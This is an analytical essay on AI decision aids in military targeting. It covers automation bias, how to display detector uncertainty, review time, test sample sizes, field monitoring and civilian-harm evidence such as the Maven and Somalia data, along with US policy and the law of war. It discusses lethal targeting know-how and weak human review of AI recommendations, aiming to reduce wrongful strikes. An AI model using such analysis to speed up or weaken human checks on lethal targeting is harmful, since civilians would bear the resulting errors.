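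Deadlines matter because people gather evidence one piece at a time. *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report of a Canadian military research project (Bryant, 2009), describes a model in which a soldier's suspicion starts at a baseline and rises or falls with each new cue. The soldier treats someone as hostile once suspicion crosses a threshold. In one illustration, the soldier sees a person carrying an AK-47, which raises suspicion, and then recognises the person as an Afghan policeman, which lowers it. A soldier who had to decide before the second cue would know only about the rifle.

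An alert is another cue, and it often comes before the operator has had a good look at the object. Contractors on the Canadian project tested the effect of expectations with 28 reservists, who patrolled a simulated village in four blocks of 12 encounters. Before some blocks, the reservists received a written warning of a general threat. In those blocks they reported more hostile contacts, but they weren't significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies marginally more often. The warning didn't come from software, but a tag such as "possible launcher" could plausibly affect how an operator sees a tarpaulin.

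### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

The most relevant experiments on reliance used a device simpler than a vision model. A soldier points a rifle at someone, a laser on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used a simulated version to study whether people rely on it as much as they should.

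To measure this, they needed a standard for the right amount of reliance. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, provides one. Suppose the device gets no reply. The soldier should fire only if what he sees is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{friend}\mid\text{no reply})}{P(\text{enemy}\mid\text{no reply})}\times\frac{C_{\text{shooting a friend}}}{C_{\text{sparing an enemy}}}$$

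Suppose an area contains 100 friends, 100 enemies and no civilians, and one friendly transponder in five is broken. The device gets no reply from 100 enemies and 20 friends. If the two errors are equally bad, $\beta^*$ is 0.2, so the soldier should fire unless the person looks at least five times more like a friend than an enemy. If half the transponders are broken, $\beta^*$ is 0.5, and the soldier should be more cautious. A soldier who behaves the same way in both cases is relying on the device incorrectly in at least one of them.

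If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, $\beta^*$ rises to 1.8 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. A missing reply is then never enough on its own, and the person also has to look like an enemy. Civilians make the device even less informative because they have no transponders. In a village with nine civilians for every enemy, at most one missing reply in ten would come from an enemy.

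According to Bryant, participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the device was. They trusted it more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it, but the link between belief and reliance was weak. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how users activated the device and how it gave its answer affected how much participants trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. A force that only asks its operators whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about how they use it.

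In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and threat targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability and the goggles both significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the two effects interacted. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed, though a modest effect could easily have gone undetected with only 12 people. Using the aid made no practical difference to reaction time.

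These results support telling operators how reliable a system is, provided its reliability is known. The experimenters set their aid's failure rate, so the figure they gave operators was accurate. A vision model's error rate can change when clouds move in, and the crew may have only the rate measured in the last test.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI advice in a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also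 depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so.

If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could be worse than none, because it might lead sceptics to trust the technology too easily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training, with exams and official qualifications, for people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations.

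Some changes from a right answer to a wrong one are sensible decisions rather than automation bias. Suppose a respondent is right about 60% of hard pictures and the algorithm about 90%, with two possible answers and independent errors. When they disagree, the algorithm is right six times out of seven, so the respondent should switch, even though one switch in seven will be a mistake. Switching is evidence of bias only when people do it more often than the algorithm's accuracy justifies.

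In May 2025, 236 of the 529 West Point cadets invited did the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think the cadets' military and AI training may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

There are other possible explanations. The cadets volunteered, in return for a small amount of course credit, and may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The public had also answered by mid-2023, so the cadets had almost two more years to learn from chatbots' mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the cadets were filling in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and they were not under fire. It doesn't show how an officer would behave after 200 recommendations on a night shift. Kahn and colleagues themselves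 describe behavioural research on automation bias in the military as limited.

### What to put on the screen

A display can express doubt in several ways. The table compares six of them, using the truck that scored 0.81.

| Display | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare box | "Military truck" | Quick to read | Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 look the same |
| Percentage | "81%" | Shows the degree of doubt | Looks precise even when it is wrong |
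| Coarse band | "Medium" | Quick to read and compare | 0.79 and 0.81 may fall in different bands |
| Reason for doubt | "Unfamiliar view" | Suggests what to check | Takes time to read |
| Age of the data | "12 seconds old" | Warns that the truck may have moved | Doesn't help with a wrong label |
| Alternative labels | "Military truck or farm lorry" | Keeps the innocent explanation in view | The right label may not be on the list |

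The best evidence comes from the Canadian project's third experiment, in which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson studied how to show the identification aid's reliability. The project had proposed three designs: a graphic that breaks up and dims as reliability falls, a gauge that fills continuously, and a gauge divided into segments. The experiment tested the first two. It also compared displays that combined reliability with the target's identity to displays that showed the two separately.

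The fading graphic improved participants' sensitivity, their ability to tell friends from enemies. Firing more readily at everyone could have hit more enemies, but it wouldn't have improved sensitivity. Participants also relied on the system more appropriately when the graphic combined identity with uncertainty, probably because they couldn't read one without seeing the other. This suggests that a detector should show its uncertainty in the box around a target, for example with a broken outline, rather than as a number at the edge of the screen.

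That experiment did not include the segmented gauge, the closest of the three to coarse bands. The argument for bands is mostly statistical. A force would have to check about 5,900 detections with a score of 0.81 to know, to within one percentage point, that such detections are right 81% of the time. It will rarely have that many from the current front and season, so a display that distinguishes 81% from 83% is more precise than the evidence supports. Three bands would fit the evidence better, if testers could show that detections in the top band are right more often than those in the middle.

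A percentage can also hide the reason for the doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) names four problems in combining evidence about a target: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object nearby, the sources may conflict, and the true identity may be one that nobody has considered. The transferable belief model, a mathematical method, can assign weight to a group of possible identities without dividing it among them. Suppose it assigns 0.3 to "military truck", 0.1 to "farm lorry" and 0.6 to "one or the other". Dividing the 0.6 equally gives "military truck" a probability of 60%. Another vehicle might get 0.6 for "military truck" and 0.4 for "farm lorry". The screen would show a 60% chance of a military truck for both vehicles, although a closer look is much more likely to settle the first case than the second, where the sources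 conflict.

Listing both labels would help with the first truck, and a note that the sources conflict would help with the second. A reason for doubt is most useful when the operator can act on it. An operator who sees "unfamiliar view" might fly round to another side, and one who sees "partly hidden" might wait until the truck comes out from under the trees.

Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026), in *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, describe a model with three levels of information to show an operator: what the system is doing and plans to do, how it reached its conclusion, and what it expects to happen. A bare detection box belongs to the first level, a reason for doubt to the second, and a vehicle's predicted position to the third. The paper doesn't test the levels on operators, and it notes that checking an AI's output can take experts extra effort.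 CSET warns that large language models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A reason like "unfamiliar view" should therefore come from a measurement, such as the distance between the new image and the training images, rather than from a language model asked to explain the label afterwards.

The argument for showing the data's age is based more on arithmetic than on experiments with operators. A truck moving at 15 metres a second can be 180 metres from its last known position after 12 seconds. A circle growing around that position would show this faster than a number. If fading already marks low reliability, the designer shouldn't also use it for age, because the operator couldn't tell an old detection from a doubtful one.

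Putting all six on one screen would give the operator too much information at once. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) listed both information overload and a lack of needed information among the things that stop soldiers from understanding what is happening around them. A vehicle crew with three seconds may have time only to see whether an outline is solid or broken. It would make sense to show the crew that one sign of doubt and keep the rest a click away, where an analyst with three minutes can check the alternatives, the sources and their ages.

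### When the score itself is wrong

Display design cannot correct a wrong confidence score. In the 2021 Air Force test, a solid outline, "90%" or "high" would each have made answers that were mostly wrong look reliable. When the score is wrong, a good display may do more harm than a bare box, because it gives operators a reason not to look again. Developers have to correct or recalibrate the score before choosing how to display it.

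Marking a box as uncertain also can't help with a target the system missed, because that target has no box. The display could at least grey out the parts of the scene that the system hasn't searched, or where haze makes its results unreliable.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A Patriot battery shot down the aircraft on 23 March, killing both crew members. The system also misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down on 2 April, killing the pilot.

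Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query and checks for a coded reply. They describe a complicated series of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch.

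The Patriot's sensor is a radar, so these weren't failures of computer vision. A radar track gives an object's position, speed and course, but no picture in which a crew might notice wings and a cockpit. The time pressure was also extreme, because a missile of the kind the system reported on 23 March could have destroyed the battery's radar. A crew that holds fire because it doubts such a label could be killed if the label is right.

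The base rate was a reason to doubt the label anyway. Suppose 2,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every missile aimed at it, and the system misclassifies one flight in 1,000 as a missile. It will then report two false missiles for every real one. A missing IFF reply is further evidence of an enemy, but only if friendly transponders and codes rarely fail. A crew that knew these figures could have judged how far to trust the label. Nobody can work them out during an attack, so the crew would have needed to see them on the screen beforehand or learn them in training.

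An operator with a camera can check the system's label against the picture, which is an advantage over a Patriot crew. The picture helps less if a truck is only 40 pixels long and the operator has two seconds to check it.

### The military case for speed

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, defended faster targeting before a House subcommittee in May 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) claims that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the Iran campaign, and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also writes that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He doesn't define either measure, so it is unclear whether the seconds include human review.

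Part of his argument is about human error. Before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and tired people miss things. Software that directs analysts to the right minute of video can make their judgements better as well as faster.

The rest of the case for speed concerns the enemy. Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the United States has to stay ahead in AI and named targeting cycles among its advantages. Finding and striking a launcher before it fires may save the people it was aimed at. Missile defence may leave no time for delay. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who hopes that an interceptor in space could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within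 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys.

These are good reasons to speed up the search for targets, but they don't all apply to the review. Suppose it takes 50 minutes to find a target and prepare a strike, and ten minutes to review it. If software cuts the first part to one minute, the total drops from 60 minutes to 11 with the review unchanged. Cutting the review to one minute would save only nine more minutes. Those nine minutes matter if a launcher is about to fire, but usually not if the target is a warehouse.

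A force that uses the saved time to produce more targets can run short of people to review them. At Maven's reported capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, 167 people would have to work at once to give each recommendation a ten-minute review. A smaller cell would have to discard many of the recommendations or shorten the reviews.

### What a person needs in order to catch a mistake

Hegseth's answer to concerns about AI errors is that "humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Critics replied at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance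 and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). All three spoke about whether the person approving a strike has the time, information and ability to challenge a recommendation.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages a target with lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't cover time-critical defensive systems. The group presents five seconds as a minimum, and it would prevent approval by reflex. But one person could still approve 720 strikes an hour at that pace. They would have time to read a label but hardly enough to compare it with another source. A better limit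 for decision support would be based on measurements of how long trained people take to make the checks a reviewer has to make.

How long real reviews take is disputed. The best-known claims concern Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, longer reviews would have solved only part of the problem. If a commander accepts a threshold at which one identification in ten is wrong, a reviewer who follows the rules will approve many of those errors, however long the review takes.

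Having time to review a recommendation also helps little if the reviewer sees only the image that misled the software. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and the reviewer mistakenly refuses five of the 90 correct ones. If he sees only the same blurred image, he may catch two of the ten errors, so 8 of the 93 strikes he approves are wrong, or 8.6%. With the same amount of time and a clear view from another sensor, he might catch eight errors, so 2 of the 87 strikes he approves would be wrong, or 2.3%.

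Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would make such a check compulsory. Introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This is sensible, but a source without AI isn't necessarily independent. The old database entry for the Minab school didn't depend on AI, and it would have confirmed the target. A second AI model with a thermal camera could be a better check. The rule would work better if it required a second source that could be right when the first was wrong.

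Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. The Pentagon's directives set some limits, but Small Wars Journal (2026) reports the objection that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise them without approval from Congress. Michael has already said that the main directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

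Within a unit, small rules can matter as much as the law. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. If commanders count strikes per shift, someone who asks for a second look seems slow, even when it prevents a mistake. A junior operator also needs to know that a reasonable refusal won't harm his career if the target turns out to be real.

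The most important rule is what the system does when the reviewer runs out of time. In some systems, the weapon fires only if a person agrees. In others, it fires unless the person supervising objects, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. If a reviewer still hasn't decided whether a farmer's truck is a threat when the deadline passes, the first kind of system holds fire and the second attacks the truck.

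## What tests and field records can show

A reviewer who has only seconds to judge a label relies on an error rate that somebody measured earlier. Testers can count errors precisely, but only in the conditions they chose. Although field records cover real conditions, often nobody knows which recorded decisions were mistakes.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare error

The claim that a detector is 95% accurate is of little use to a commander unless it specifies the target, place, weather and sensor. A more useful result could be that the system labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military over farmland in spring, in daylight and light rain, with a given camera at 300 to 600 metres. Testers also need to report how often the system misses targets under the same conditions, since a system that never raises an alert would meet that standard.

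Suppose testers run $n$ independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

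Good systems can fail this test. A system that errs on average once in 2,000 trials has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000, and even one that errs once in 10,000 has a 26% chance. Testers can plan for more trials and allow a few errors, as long as they set the number beforehand. Bad systems can also pass if developers get enough attempts. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so if a developer submits 14 equally bad versions, the odds are about even that at least one passes.

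The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2,900 of the 3,000 trials took place in clear weather and 100 in fog, the bound for fog alone is 3 in 100. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 produced about ten false alerts a day in the earlier example.

The trials have to be independent, and frames from the same video aren't. Suppose 3,000 frames come from ten videos, and the detector either recognises the vehicle throughout a video or misses it throughout. The testers then have only ten trials, and after ten successes the true failure rate could still be 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is only approximate for small $n$.) The 3,316 frames of the STORE test come from 80 videos, so if each video counted as one trial, a test with no mistakes would show only that the true failure rate was below about 4%. Ten videos of the same tank on the same afternoon aren't fully independent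 either. Adding vehicles, sites and days gives much more information than adding frames.

### Testing the reviewers along with the software

Suppose 1 in 100 of the software's recommendations is wrong and human reviewers catch 80% of those. They would then approve 2 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, compared with 10 if every recommendation were approved. But the reviewers' catch rate is hard to measure because they rarely see a wrong recommendation. To observe their response to 100 wrong recommendations, testers would have to show them about 10,000 recommendations, which would take about 167 hours at a minute each.

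Testers could plant extra errors so that 1 in 10 recommendations is wrong, which cuts the testing time to about 17 hours. But a reviewer who sees a mistake every 10 minutes will probably be more watchful than one who sees a mistake every 100 minutes, so reviewers would catch a larger share of errors in the test than in the field. Long shifts with few planted errors take more time but are more realistic.

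The test also needs crews who do the same job without the software. If aided crews wrongly approve 2% of harmless objects, that is better than an unaided rate of 5% but worse than an unaided rate of 1%. Each crew can work both with and without the software, on different footage, so that differences in skill between crews aren't mistaken for an effect of the software.

### Monitoring a system in use

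Even a good test goes out of date as the season, the enemy and the software change, so a force has to keep measuring the system's performance. It can start by logging, for each recommendation, the image, the software version, the threshold, the score, what the operator saw and decided, and how long the decision took. Without such a log, a force may be unable to say whether software had any part in a strike, as with the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

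Analysts then have to check a sample of the decisions against better evidence. If they check only the alerts that operators accepted, they can estimate how many of those were wrong, but they learn nothing about the real targets that operators refused or the detector missed. The sample should therefore include refused alerts and objects that raised no alert.

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, 9,882 raised no alert. Suppose 400 of these scored just below the threshold. If analysts check 200 of the 400 and find one missed vehicle, they can estimate that the group contains about two. If they also check 200 of the other 9,482 and find none, the upper bound for that group is 1.5%, or about 140 missed vehicles. After 30 days of checking 200 new objects a day without finding one, the bound would fall to about five missed vehicles a day. Analysts also have to look at randomly chosen stretches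 of video, because objects the system never boxed don't appear in the log.

Retraining a detector on field records can teach it to repeat past mistakes, and testing may not reveal this. If a strike report wrongly lists a farmer's truck as a military one, a test set built from such reports will count the detector as correct when it makes the same error.

Each update needs a new test, because it can make the system better at one thing and worse at another, as fine-tuning did in the STORE test. Testers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same recorded footage and studying the cases where their outputs differ. They have to withhold some footage from the developers, because a detector trained on the test footage will do well on it even if it does badly on new footage.

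A force should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop using a system. If the error rate in testing was 1 in 1,000 and later checks of 1,000 decisions find four errors, a pause would be reasonable, because the chance of finding four or more is only about 2% if the rate still holds. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account, even after grave harm to civilians.

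It is unclear how much of this monitoring the Pentagon does. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's 300-plus AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO reported the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

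Other changes favour speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September memo from Hegseth forbids the services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This saves work when nothing has changed. But a retrained detector can behave quite differently in a system that looks the same from outside, and the system could go without a new review if officials don't count retraining as material. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems under a reorganisation Hegseth ordered the same month. The people who want a system in the field would then also help to judge whether it is ready.

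### Why it is hard to learn the truth after a strike

All these checks need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what an object was, but a strike often destroys the evidence. The attacking force may have no troops nearby, and its main record may be the same video that misled the operator.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what happened in a strike, but this takes too much work to do for every detection a system makes. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي* recounts that the Guardian investigated a November 2025 strike on the Somali town of Jamaame using photographs, video, witnesses and X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds, and concluded that the strike had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children.

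Official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ greatly. According to Al Jazeera, US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that the US military confirmed or that had what Airwars considers fair reporting. Airwars explains elsewhere that it gives a range because local sources often report different numbers and the forces involved rarely track the effects of their own attacks.

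Part of the gap may come from how the military classifies the dead. The Intercept (2019) describes a case in which the military labeled a dead person a terrorist even though it apparently hadn't linked that person to the armed group al-Shabaab. If a force counts people as combatants because it struck them, its records will show almost no mistakes, even if it makes many.

Militaries may also admit civilian deaths so late that a detector has since gone through many updates. In a report that Congress required and that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command no longer shares casualty figures or assessments of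 civilian harm for Somalia, though it had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians is Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, which The Intercept also published in November 2026. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

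| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher rate, which is less certain than the increase in strikes. The risk per strike rose from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64 strikes) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153). If the risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

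In March 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny notes that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without any software.

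The dates could help separate the causes. The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. If harm per strike rose in the spring of 2017 and then stayed level, the rules are the more likely cause. A second rise after December would point to something else, perhaps Maven. The two-year totals can't show when harm rose, and with only 64 strikes in the first period, monthly figures might not show it clearly either.

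Analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the early version of Maven, so it is also unclear how much anyone used it in the second period. If they ignored it for months, many strikes in the "after" column had nothing to do with it. The military keeps secret which strikes the software aided. The sources of the data also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the second period ended in 2020.

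Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and doesn't claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. But these figures couldn't have revealed a modest benefit, because the totals could be the same even if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while the new rules made each one more dangerous.

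### The case that software prevents human errors

The best argument for machine assistance is that software and people make different mistakes, so a detector can help analysts without being better than they are, as long as it finds some of what they miss. Maven, for example, detected the shepherd much faster than the analyst had. Suppose people overlook a civilian near the target in 10% of strikes, and a detector independently finds 80% of the civilians they overlook. If the crew heeds the warnings, the share falls to 2%. A detector that found only half would still cut it to 5%.

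This is convincing for software that warns of civilians, but less so for software that finds targets, because each new target creates another opportunity for harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, according to Bot Mutiny. The company may well be right that it could help, but the public evidence is a test video and some anecdotes, and nobody has published a count of strikes that a warning stopped.

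Supporters may also be measuring civilian harm per strike while critics measure the total. Suppose software makes each strike 30% less harmful to civilians but lets a force carry out 2.4 times as many strikes, about the increase in Somalia. Total civilian harm then rises by 68% (0.7 × 2.4 = 1.68), so both sides can be right that strikes have become safer and that more civilians are dying. Neither measure shows whether the extra strikes were worth it, because that depends on what they achieved.

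To settle the argument, a force would need to record, for every strike, whether software found the target, ranked it, warned of civilians or did nothing. It would also need to record the rules in force, the type of target, the weapon, the place and the time. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a review of 884 air operations, links civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and finds that night attacks produced the largest share of those casualties. If crews use Maven more at night, when targets and their families are often at home, a simple comparison would make the software appear responsible for harm caused by the timing. People outside the unit would have to assess the harm, and the record would have to include strikes that crews cancelled, because errors prevented that way don't appear in casualty counts.

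To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without. A fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 of each. Airwars had 217 strikes in all. The Iran campaign had enough strikes, but Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there, so there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

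A force could get better evidence by introducing warnings about civilians in some units a few months before others, choosing the order by lot. Before that, it could also run the software on live missions without showing crews the warnings, then check which ones would have mattered. This trial run would show what the software can detect without exposing anyone to its mistakes, but not whether crews would act on the warnings.

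### What American policy and the law of war require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and last revised, as far as is publicly known, in January 2023. It calls for realistic testing before use and further testing after changes to the system. It also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or request operator input.

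Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted. The review may matter less in practice than the rules suggest. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

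The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that it excludes cyber capabilities. The Maven Smart System carries no weapon, so it doesn't fit easily into either category. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon should expand to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets. The proposed United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons would have a similar gap, because its definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target.

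The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still discussing in late July what the update should contain. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left time to analyse the risks and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets.

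The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. In the April 2026 revision, which it hasn't published, the Pentagon envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the revision doesn't include them. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

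The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a system counts as a weapon. The first Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States hasn't ratified it, but the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty doesn't set a maximum error rate. A crew under fire may have time only to glance at the picture, while a targeting cell with an hour and a second drone can do much more and is legally obliged to. Software can therefore increase what the duty requires, because a check that once took a day may now take minutes. Test results also have some legal weight, since a commander who knows that a detector fails in fog has less excuse for relying on it in fog, but commanders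 can take the results into account only if they have been told about them.

### Keeping a system within tested conditions

A force can't test a system under every condition, but it can restrict the system's use to the conditions it has tested by limiting the types of target, the area or the duration.

A limit on target type is only as reliable as the detector that applies it. If a force allows the system to suggest only military trucks, the system will still suggest a farmer's truck that the detector has mislabelled as military. Such limits work best for targets like large warships, which look nothing like civilian objects, and work poorly for people.

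Limits on where the system may recommend targets depend on navigation rather than on the detector's classification. If a farmer's truck is in a village outside the permitted area, the system won't recommend it as a target, however the detector classifies it. The limit also keeps the terrain and the base rate of real targets closer to those in the test. But a navigation error can make the system place a vehicle on the wrong side of the boundary, and civilians can enter an area that was empty when the limit was set.

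A time limit on a mission gives a detector fewer chances to make a mistake. If a drone passes 20 civilian vehicles a minute and mislabels 1 in 1,000, it will average 0.2 mistakes in ten minutes and 2.4 in two hours. A shorter mission also leaves less time for fog to form or a family to arrive, but the detector can still mislabel the first vehicle it sees.

None of the three limits deals directly with weather that was already bad at the start, so a force also needs limits on visibility and light. Outside these limits, a decision-support system could still show boxes but withhold any suggestion to strike.

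Narrow limits also make thorough testing practical. The earlier example had 1,200 combinations of vehicle, season, time of day, angle and sensor, which would take 3.6 million trials at 3,000 each. A force that used the system only for two types of vehicle, in summer, by day and with one sensor would have ten combinations, one for each vehicle and angle, and would need 30,000 trials. When autumn came, it would have to turn off the strike suggestions until testers had finished the autumn trials.
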